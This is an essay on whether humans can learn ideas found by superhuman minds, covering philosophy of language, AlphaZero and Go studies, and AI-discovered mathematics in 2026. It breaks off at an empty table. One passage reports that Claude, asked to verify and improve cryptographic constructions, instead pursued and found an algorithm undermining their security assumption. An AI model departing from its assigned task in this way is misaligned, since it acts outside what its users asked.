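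Davidson also discussed languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) Your friend has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently. If the view is good, you will probably decide that they use the word differently. Davidson thought all interpretation works like this. We have to assume that other people are right about most things before we can make sense of anything they say, and when a disagreement remains, we are never forced to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

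If Davidson is right, the phrase "the high beyond" would have no clear meaning, so it would be a mistake to call the high beyond empty. The universality thesis would have the same problem, because Davidson warned that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are all one either. Anyone who uses his argument to show that humans can understand whatever any mind can is therefore claiming more than he did.

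The argument is strongest against a language we cannot translate at all, but a superhuman mind built by people would probably speak excellent English. We would understand most of what it told us and fail to understand only some of its terms. Davidson allowed that we can be clear about translation failures if they are "local enough", because the successful translation around them makes them intelligible.

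Such a machine might explain in plain English how it forecasts earthquakes, until it comes to a term that no lesson makes clearer to us. We could still check the forecasts. If those it makes using the term come true, and those it makes without it are no better than guesses, the term carries information about earthquakes. This doesn't quite prove that the term expresses a concept. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to the right flowers, and few people conclude that bees have concepts. But the machine also reasons in English about thousands of other subjects, so it would be odd to assume that it isn't thinking when it uses the one term we can't understand.

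Tarski's rule also leaves a gap in Davidson's argument. It requires a translation into the language used to state the account of truth, but that language need not be a human one. A superhuman mind could fill in the second half of each statement in its own terms. To close the gap, Davidson has to add that our idea of truth cannot extend further than our ability to translate, which Thomas Nagel denied.

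### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Nagel's reply, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, count and argue, but they cannot learn Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Nagel asks readers to imagine a world where everyone is like this and there have never been any adults. One inhabitant, whom he calls Realist junior, wonders whether there are things about the world that nobody like him could ever find out or understand.

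Realist junior cannot give an example of a concept beyond his grasp, but he is right that there are some, because electricity obeys Maxwell's equations in his world too. A junior Davidson might tell him he was talking nonsense and convince everybody else, but would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why the same thought should become meaningless when an adult human has it.

Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than the goldfish because they can use language and think abstractly. His example suggests that a mind can pass Hanson's threshold and still miss something. One could object that we understand the example only because we know what the children are missing, and nobody can tell us what we are missing. That is a good reason to doubt whether we are missing anything, but it doesn't make the question meaningless, since Realist junior had nobody to tell him what he was missing either.

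Nagel's example is much less useful for deciding whether the high beyond contains anything. A mental age of nine means doing about as well on tests as an average nine-year-old, and some real nine-year-olds do far better. The mathematician Terence Tao was taking university courses at that age. Since the boundary depends on what the most brilliant member of a species can grasp, a population with an average mental age of nine might include somebody who could learn Maxwell's equations and explain them to a few others. Nagel has to stipulate that nobody in his imaginary world could do this, but the two sides disagree about whether some such limit applies to every human.

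Given enough time, an ordinary nine-year-old's mind might also learn some of what seems impossible for it. Nobody knows what such a mind could learn from fifty years of patient lessons, because real children's minds mature long before then. Nagel's example therefore shows that the high beyond is a meaningful idea, but leaves open how likely it is that humans are in the children's position.

### Hofweber on facts nobody could state

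In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber asks the narrower question of whether there are facts that humans cannot even state. He calls a fact ineffable if humans could not represent it in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. The distances between all the grains of sand on Earth are not ineffable in this sense. About 10<sup>24</sup> grains have some 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> distances between them, too many to state in a lifetime, but any one of them is easy to state. Hofweber's test for the interesting cases is whether a creature that knew the fact and had mastered our language would still be unable to tell us. This is close to the definition of the high beyond, but it concerns stating a fact rather than grasping it.

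Hofweber first argues that there are facts humans cannot state. One of his arguments is another comparison with animals, this time with a honeybee, which cannot represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis. He also argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the facts humans can state were all the facts there are.

A further argument for ineffable facts depends on counting, but it is weaker than it sounds. A language has finitely many words and its sentences are finitely long, so we could in principle put them all in one endless list, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list has a separate entry for every real number. Each real number has its own fact, that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. But the numbers left out are endless decimals like those we know, and we lack only names for them. Hofweber does not count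 a fact as ineffable merely because we have no name for some object in it.

He nevertheless concludes that nothing is ineffable, because of what he thinks people are doing when they talk about facts. If his daughter wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. "Something" here doesn't pick out a thing in the world. It generalises over ways of finishing the sentence: she wants a unicorn, or a bicycle, or a biscuit, and so on. Hofweber thinks that "every fact" works in the same way. "We can express every fact" sums up an endless series of claims, one for each sentence of our language: we can express that snow is white, we can express that copper conducts electricity, and so on. Each claim is true, so "we can express every fact" is true as well. (In the full version, the sentences may contain words like "it" that stand for any object at all, which takes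 care of the nameless numbers.)

Hofweber expects readers to think this is a trick, like that of a man who says he owns everything but uses "everything" to cover only his own things. Hofweber says that, unlike the man, he isn't restricting what a word normally covers, because talk about facts was never about a collection of things that could be larger or smaller. Whether he is right depends largely on how people use sentences about facts, which he calls an empirical question. He takes a side but doesn't claim to have settled it.

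Even if Hofweber is right about language, Nagel's children are a problem for him. They could go through their sentences one at a time and conclude that they could express every fact. That would be true in their language, but they would be no closer to learning Maxwell's equations. A superhuman mind might think the same about us. Hofweber accepts that aliens could outdo us in many ways, but holds that we could not truly say that they represented more facts than we do. He may be right, but we might still be unable to learn what they tried to teach us.

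He also distinguishes the ineffable from the incomprehensible. Perhaps no one can comprehend why anything exists, but anyone can state that something does. Even if he is right that we can state every fact, there could still be many that no human understands, so the high beyond could contain as much as before.

Hofweber offers readers who reject his theory of language an explanation of why nobody seems to run into an ineffable fact. If you add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, you always get another whole number. Somebody who knew only these three operations would never come across one half, although it lies between 0 and 1. The facts we can state might be like the whole numbers. If their causes and explanations were always facts we could state too, scientists could keep asking questions for ever without noticing that anything was missing. Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis.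 If it is true, we should expect the long success of science even if humans are severely limited.

But asking why may be more like dividing whole numbers. Six divided by two is a whole number, but seven divided by two isn't. Someone who had tried only numbers that divide evenly would think that whole numbers were enough. If Colin McGinn is right that humans can't grasp the link between brain and consciousness, then asking about that link is like dividing seven by two, because we can ask the question but can't conceive of the answer.

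### Eklund on alien languages

Hofweber thinks that if there are ineffable facts, the main reason would be that human sentences have the wrong structure to express them. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, explores this possibility in *Alien Structure* (2024). His handout *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024) defines one language as alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways of combining them, that affect what its sentences mean. New vocabulary alone doesn't make a language alien.

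Eklund's simplest example comes from logic. In propositional logic, the smallest units are whole sentences, so "All humans are mortal", "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal" become *p*, *q* and *r*. Nothing in the notation shows that the third follows from the first two. Predicate logic can show this because it has separate symbols for individuals and for properties. It is therefore alien relative to propositional logic. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every language familiar to us.

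In familiar languages, we describe the world as objects that have properties, as in "Socrates is wise". Eklund imagines an explorer who visits a planet whose inhabitants have advanced technology but a language without nouns, verbs, adjectives or anything else that fits our categories. She learns their language. Some of them learn when to utter our sentences, but they find it incredible that the world could contain objects with properties, as those sentences require.

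Eklund also borrows a story from the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. An Earthling tells a Martian that noun phrases refer to things, and that they combine with verb phrases to make sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences combine with another kind of unit to make something with a third relation to the world, and so on upwards. The Earthling answers that we stop at sentences. Eklund thinks it is a very good question why any language should have to stop there.

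Mahant (2025), in a review also titled *Alien Structure*, sums up Eklund's main argument as "Why not?" Eklund thinks it would be a miracle if the languages we happen to know included every possible kind. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how different the others could be, and examples are surprisingly hard to give. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, a short popular article, Eklund mentions a language without nouns that Jorge Luis Borges invented for a story. In it, "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Readers understand this odd sentence at once, and Eklund agrees that it is still built from a familiar category, the verb.

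Every proposed example faces what Eklund calls the disguise objection. If he explains an alien sentence in English, a critic can say it was an ordinary sentence in disguise, and if he explains it only in the alien language, the critic can doubt that it means anything. Eklund replies that this makes it hard to argue from examples but does not show that there are no alien languages. Mahant adds that, since the difference is supposed to lie in meaning, not grammar, beings who made exactly the sounds of English might be expressing something alien, and it is unclear how anybody would find out. Mahant notes that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested something similar about the output of AI systems.

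Eklund allows that people might be able to learn and use an alien language, in which case everything it expresses could lie in the low beyond. Eklund's explorer learned one, and students who begin with propositional logic move on to predicate logic within weeks.

### Naming an idea without grasping it

People can refer to an idea without understanding it. In September 1994 the mathematician Andrew Wiles repaired his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by going back to an approach he had earlier abandoned. Anybody who has read that sentence can refer to the approach, though very few readers could say what it is. "The idea that mind used to forecast the earthquake" could refer to a superhuman concept in the same way, although it would refer to nothing if the machine had made millions of small adjustments instead of using a single idea. This answers the worry about the notebook, because people could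 have good evidence that a concept exists, and argue about it by name, without ever grasping it.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues against Eklund using the example of angels who have a word, "flurg", for something that none of our words describes. A listener can introduce a new English word and stipulate that it stands for whatever the angels mean by "flurg", if they mean anything. Eklund had already objected that such a word might stand for the right thing but would not represent it in the way the angels do. Richardson answers that the listener can stipulate this too, by giving the new word a logical form that preserves whatever matters in the angels' word. He admits that this might be hard or impossible in practice. It is also unclear what the listener would gain, since they still couldn't describe the structure that the new word copies.

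Richardson thinks the listener lacks understanding. The listener may know that "flurg" stands for a certain thing but cannot have the thought an angel would have on hearing the word. Richardson therefore proposes calling a language alien if understanding it takes mental resources that human languages don't require. This definition comes closer to the high beyond than Eklund's does, but still doesn't match it. A language that people could understand only by forming mental pictures might count as alien, because English doesn't require such pictures, even though most people can form them.

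Naming a concept cannot count as grasping it, because then we could grasp any concept just by giving it a name, and the high beyond would be trivially empty. Hofweber saw a similar problem for his own question. If a god gave us a name for every fact we could not express, we could "state" each one by saying that it was true. But a pupil who says "Fact 17 is true" in this way has only learned to trust the teacher, and still doesn't know what the fact is.

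A concept, a fact or an explanation can be out of reach on its own. A child who lacks the concept of a prime number can, in effect, discover that seven is prime by finding that seven stones form a rectangle only when they lie in a single row. Anyone can state that Antihydra, a small Turing machine that keeps multiplying by one and a half, never stops. But if that is true, there may be a reason for it that no human could grasp, even if every word in the explanation were familiar.

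| What is out of reach | What humans could still do | Main objection to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | Refer to it by description and check results that depend on it | Davidson: we could not tell such concepts from noise |
| A fact | Learn that another mind knows something they cannot state | Hofweber: "every fact" covers only what our language can express |
| An explanation of a fact they can state | State the fact, perhaps confirm it, and ask why it holds | The universality thesis: enough time and memory would make any explanation graspable |

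Davidson's argument is strongest against a high beyond with no connection to anything people can say or check. Nagel's example suggests that even this idea is meaningful, though no human could ever have evidence for or against it. A high beyond with more connections to human life is much harder to dismiss. A superhuman mind might explain facts we can state, using ideas we can name and whose results we can test, perhaps even in written English. The explanation would still lie in the high beyond if no human could grasp it. Davidson has no objection to this, since most of what the mind told us would be translatable, and neither does Hofweber, who allows that we may be unable to understand things we can state. Whether any explanation is like this depends on whether human brains can grasp it, which no theory of meaning or truth can settle.

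## What long proofs and machine-found ideas show

Ideas that machines found first are a better test of whether humans could learn a superhuman mind's ideas than quantum mechanics or relativity, which humans thought of themselves. Since the 1970s computers have completed proofs too long for anyone to read, since 2016 programs have beaten the best human players at Go, and in 2026 AI models settled several famous open problems in mathematics. In each case people then tried to understand what the machine had done.

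### Proofs too long to read

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976. If the theorem were false, some maps would need five colours, and one of those maps would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand small arrangements of countries and showed, largely by hand, that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then worked for more than a thousand hours to show that it could not contain any. Shrinking an arrangement gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough, and the computer showed for each arrangement that a colouring of the smaller map can always be turned into a colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours.

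The outline of the proof is easy to grasp, but nobody has gone through the computer's share of the work by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Until then a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read all of it and see that it worked. Appel and Haken's proof has a gap, which they filled with a report that a computer had run a program and got a certain result. Tymoczko considered this experimental evidence, which meant that mathematicians knew the theorem partly in the way that physicists know the charge of the electron.

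Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he writes that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself, first for tedious lemmas and then for whole theorems. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of his results, but they trust him so much that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought that people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that the two practices had the same form.

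Humans taught by a superhuman mind could end up like these Martians, with many true theorems they could use but not explain. But it is unclear from the story why the Martians fail. Simon's missing proofs may contain ideas that no other Martian could grasp, or they may just be a great many easy steps.

Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it and has nothing to do with what makes it a proof. On this view, using a computer is just another way of checking. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to verify a later version of the entire argument, including the parts that people had done by hand. That removed most of the doubt about the theorem, but it did not make the proof easier to take in.

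Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far longer proof in 2016. They showed that you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The number 7,825 belongs to several such triples, including 625<sup>2</sup> + 7,800<sup>2</sup> = 7,825<sup>2</sup> and 5,180<sup>2</sup> + 5,865<sup>2</sup> = 7,825<sup>2</sup>. If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can be neither colour. Every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 leads to a conflict of this kind.

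There are 2<sup>7825</sup> ways to colour the numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits. The three researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processors took two days to rule them all out. The full proof filled 200 terabytes. Someone reading twenty characters a second, day and night, would need more than 300,000 years to finish it.

No step in the proof is hard, however, and a student could learn the method in a few lessons. People don't know of a reason why the limit falls at 7,825, and, as with Antihydra, there may not be one. A proof can therefore be impossible for humans to read even if it contains no concepts from the high beyond.

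The geometer William Thurston described what such proofs leave out in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was. He saw the job of mathematicians as advancing human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems as only one way to do it. He listed many ways to think about a derivative, including as the slope of a tangent, the speed at one instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, a rule for manipulating symbols, and what you see when you look at a curve under stronger and stronger microscopes. All agree with the formal definition, but someone who knows only one will miss things that are obvious to someone who knows several.

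Thurston had learned this from his own early career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, a little like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some warned students against entering it. His proofs were correct, but he had written them tersely for experts, and few people had learned the way of thinking behind them. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining, and that field grew.

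The mathematicians who gave up on foliations could have understood the subject. A machine that published correct theorems quickly but explained them badly could lead people to give up on a whole science in the same way, even if all its results lay in the low beyond and could have been explained to them.

### Lessons from game-playing programs

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it reached any ideas it shares with human players independently, and it may have ideas that no human player has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of these new ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

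AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that a position can have more or less of it. AlphaZero compares several lines of play before it moves, so they took a line it chose and a line it rejected. They then searched for a direction along which positions from the chosen line consistently scored higher, using as few of the numbers as possible. For example, if a position consisted of only three numbers, and the positions in the chosen line differed from the rejected ones only in having a larger second number, the direction would be (0, 1, 0). Nobody knows in advance what any direction means in chess terms.

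This method yields many directions, each a candidate concept. To find the ones that could be taught, Schut and colleagues tested each on a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero that usually missed the stronger version's moves in the relevant positions. They trained the student on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. They discarded the concept if the student did no better than after training on unrelated positions, and the great majority of candidates failed.

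The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They found the main directions along which positions varied in a collection of human games and in a collection of AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's main directions than from the same number of human ones. This tests whether a concept was common in recorded human play, so a player might still have known a concept that passed but rarely had occasion to use it.

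Four of the world's leading grandmasters then took lessons. First, each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero would have played. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, which nobody had explained to them in words.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves in the third phase than in the first. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58 per cent, from 25 to 42 per cent and from 38 to 44 per cent. There were so few positions that the smallest gain was a single extra puzzle. No control group of grandmasters practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of position, or from guessing that the natural move was probably wrong.

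A larger sample would make the average gain more certain, but a single clear success would show that the low beyond had contained something. It is harder to establish what the grandmasters learned. Grasping an idea requires being able to apply it to new cases without the teacher and to say why it holds. The grandmasters could do the first, but a better score does not show that they could do the second, because a strong player may pick up a feel for a type of position without being able to put it into words.

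Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this only for the small fraction of candidates that passed the tests. The discarded ones may have been meaningless, too subtle for the student program, or impossible for any human to learn, and the experiment could not distinguish these cases. A weaker chess program is also not a reliable stand-in for a grandmaster. It has the same design as its teacher, so it might easily learn something that a person never could.

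Go offers evidence from many more people. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move by how it changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose quickly after AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

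Some of this improvement was imitation, since professionals can memorise a program's openings. But more than half of it came from moves that differed from the program's choice, so players could not have copied them. An earlier paper by Shin and two other colleagues found that professionals' decisions improved mainly after programs became available that gave something closer to an explanation of their moves, such as the continuations they predicted, and much less when players had only AlphaGo's moves.

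For generations, Go teachers discouraged players from invading an opponent's corner early, because this gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. The new programs did it constantly. Professionals soon followed, and they can now explain that it works because the invader gains secure territory and the wall is worth less than people used to think.

An even clearer example came in 2023, when researchers trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo could not detect the danger when an opponent slowly built a large ring of stones around one of its groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, studied this trick and then won fourteen of fifteen games against a top program without computer help during play. He could explain the idea in a sentence, and he also used it successfully against another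 program. No human player seems to have known of the weakness before a machine found it, yet a person was able to understand it. But the idea was very simple, and the first things people learn from machines are unlikely to include the hardest.

### The mathematics of 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers. After decades of tiny improvements, computer scientists adopted the working hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent was 3. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM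 method saves only about one per cent of the steps, even ignoring its overheads. The result matters because many other results assumed that no such method existed.

The AI model Claude found the algorithm. An employee of its developer, Anthropic, had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found a way to solve the problem whose difficulty made the constructions secure. It did this with no human input, in a session of 16 million output tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two specialists in the subject.

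Their explanation begins with earlier research, which had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying a tall, narrow grid of numbers by a short, wide one, when only a few scattered entries of the large product are needed. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This would not work well with most fast methods. It works with Coppersmith's because of an unusually sparse identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981, which makes many of the operations unnecessary. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other identities and failed.

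Their paper is good evidence that they grasp the result. They replaced one of Claude's steps with known ones, worked out a version that can answer questions about single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute parts of three further conjectures. They also explain which parts survive and why. They used the public version of Claude to check details and help with the writing, but the formal check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, came only after they finished the paper.

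The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture fell in early November. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it to find out whether quantum computers need special patterns in their data to be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup whose system found the proof, explains the mathematics with a dial connected to a row of switches. Take four switches, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off, and let the dial read

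0.1 + 0.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>3</sub>.

The influence of a switch is the change in the reading when you flip it, squared and averaged over all sixteen settings. Flipping the fourth switch always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third has an influence of 0.01. The first matters only when the second is on, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.02. The degree *d* is the largest number of switches multiplied together, here 2. According to the conjecture, if the reading of a dial like this stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, at least one switch must have a substantial influence. How large that influence must be depends on *d* and on how much the reading varies, but not on the number of switches.

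An ordinary computer can use this to simulate a quantum one. The quantum computer's chance of answering yes behaves like the dial, and the bits of its data are the switches. The ordinary computer looks up the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and so on until the rest hardly affect that chance. For most data, it needs to look up only a modest number of bits.

The startup's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) sets it out in sixty pages and describes it as elementary, which in mathematics means that it avoids advanced tools, though it is not necessarily easy. Four researchers then worked through it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) presents it in four main steps and traces each to earlier work.

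The central idea is a fractional certificate, which assigns each switch a weight for a given setting of the switches, so that flipping any group of them changes the reading by at most their combined weight. When all four switches in the example are off, a weight of 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for each of the others is enough, for a total of 0.8. Other researchers had already proved that the total never needs to exceed a fixed multiple of *d*<sup>2</sup>. The new proof shows that the weight cannot shift between switches from setting to setting so much that no switch matters much overall.

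Besides confirming the steps, Blanc and colleagues point out that the degree enters the argument in only one place, and they explain why a weaker form of the main inequality, which was largely known before, would not have been enough. Their version gives a weaker numerical bound, which they accepted in exchange for clarity.

Another group gave even better evidence that people had understood the main idea. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent four months on a different approach, with help from ChatGPT, but they lacked one ingredient. Their paper, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), is dated four days after the sixty-page proof appeared. It reproves a special case of that proof's inequality from scratch and uses it in their own framework. The main argument fits on a few pages and covers a more general measure of difficulty. Someone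 who had only checked the original line by line could hardly have used its key idea in another proof.

Both groups used AI models, so their papers don't show exactly how much the human authors could explain without help. The definition of the low beyond allows a person any tools, but it also requires the person to be able to handle new cases after the teacher has gone. A published paper is weaker evidence of that ability than it was before machines could write papers.

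Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it in Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and experts had checked and understood it. He joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He also thought that people would very likely have found a proof with some more years. If so, the idea was in the low beyond, but close to what humans already had.

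Later in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network. It takes time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

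This result also settled the running time of an older algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran described an algorithm for the same problem and proved that no other could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast it was. Its running time remained unknown for twenty-four years. Since a linear-time method exists, theirs must be linear too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

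The best-known result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is also the one that people understand least. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function equals zero. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper.

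Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in a public library before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in the library. Several independent programs checked every step, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These checks don't require anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. The communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. A day later, the German site KIberblick noted in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had yet understood the proof.

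MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account of how the proof came about. He says he began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) includes a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

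The length of the proof is a poor measure of how hard those ideas are. Alpöge first announced that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke, and the real figure is about 60,000. Someone who read fifty pages a day would finish in a little over three years, though not necessarily with an understanding of the proof. Alpöge also wrote of his own proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". A machine that searches until a checker accepts its proof does not need to remove unnecessary steps, and the central idea may turn out to be short enough to explain in a seminar.

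An earlier result suggests that whether people get an explanation depends largely on what they ask for. In August 2026 Anthropic described a more modest discovery that Claude had made about the zeros of the same function after being asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague then studied how the new results related to earlier ones. They had an explanation to start from, whereas mathematicians studying the November proof have to extract one from the code.

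People have checked the Riemann proof but do not yet grasp it. Two weeks is too soon to place it in the high beyond, since expert readers spent months on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans wrote for other humans.

### Ideas that nobody has explained

The successful lessons show that the low beyond was not empty, but most of them concern new combinations of familiar parts. The 3SUM algorithm depends on an identity from 1981, and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture builds on several earlier lines of research. Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra learned mathematics from human writing and solved problems that people had posed, so their ideas are only a slightly less biased sample than quantum mechanics. AlphaZero's concepts are further from human thought because it never studied human games, but chess has few enough pieces and rules that a grandmaster can already say a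 great deal about any position.

The lessons are much weaker evidence about the high beyond, because the methods that produced them left out whatever people could not learn. Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that a student could acquire. Mathematicians write expositions of proofs they have understood and seldom publish accounts of proofs they could not understand. Suppose machines had produced a hundred new ideas and no human could ever grasp fifty of them. We would have clear papers about some of the other fifty, and the rest would be discarded candidates, unread files and code that a checker had accepted. The record would look much the same if humans could grasp all hundred but had only had time to study a few.

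Some of the unexplained material is public. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. Landymore describes the proofs as incomprehensible and impractically long. Successes like the 3SUM paper come from the small part of this output that somebody thought worth weeks of expert attention. The rest may be difficult, badly written or just less interesting.

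Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, first published in *Nature* in 2000, is about people who can see how much they are missing. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, people whose brains were enhanced before birth, now do all the important science and share it by transferring thoughts directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists try to interpret the metahumans' work. Some study cryptic translations of metahuman publications, some take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and others study a huge accelerator under the Gobi Desert from a distance by detecting the particles that escape from it.

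The human scientists in Chiang's story make progress. Experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of some ten-year-old metahuman publications on genetics. Each success would move an idea out of the low beyond, since a human had now learned it. But the scientists also have terabytes of text that they cannot read, so nobody in the story could mistake the few ideas they have deciphered for a fair sample of what the metahumans know.

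Even so, they can't tell how much of the unread text lies in the high beyond. The metahumans write for one another and have no interest in teaching, and a brilliant human with only a bad translation would struggle with ideas that a patient teacher could explain in a month. Number theorists who want to understand the Riemann proof are in a better position because they have the complete text in a language they can read, and they can ask Alpöge and Claude questions.

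## How anyone could tell where the boundary lies

Suppose number theorists question Alpöge and Claude about the Riemann proof for ten years, and at the end one of the theorists can explain why the hypothesis is true and use the reason to solve a related problem. That would prove that the idea had been in the low beyond. If none of them could do this, the idea might still be in the low beyond, because a better lesson might work in the eleventh year. A concept belongs to the high beyond only if every possible lesson would fail with every human, and nobody can try every lesson.

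Turing machines are lopsided in the same way. Seeing a machine stop proves that it stops, but watching it run for a trillion steps doesn't prove that it will run forever. Mathematicians know that Skelet #17 will run forever because they worked it out from the machine's rules. A proof that some concept lies in the high beyond would also have to come from argument. It would have to establish a limit on human brains, such as the four or so variables that people in Halford's experiment could consider together, and then show that nobody could grasp the concept within that limit, however cleverly a teacher divided it up. Yudkowsky's complexity barrier doesn't show this, only that people can't store everything. Nobody knows how to rule out every way of dividing up a concept, so for now the evidence would consist mostly of failed attempts to teach it.

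### What a failed lesson can mean

Some ignorance, such as not knowing what Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, has nothing to do with the boundary. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press, 2017) points out that knowing something requires both being able to represent how things might be and having good enough reasons to think they are that way. McGinn counts unsolved crimes among his mysteries in *Ignorance, Error, and Mystery*, but a detective without witnesses or fingerprints can represent what might have happened and lacks only good enough reasons to believe one account.

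A superhuman teacher could supply the evidence, and the lesson might still fail for several reasons.

| Cause of the failure | A test for it |
|---|---|
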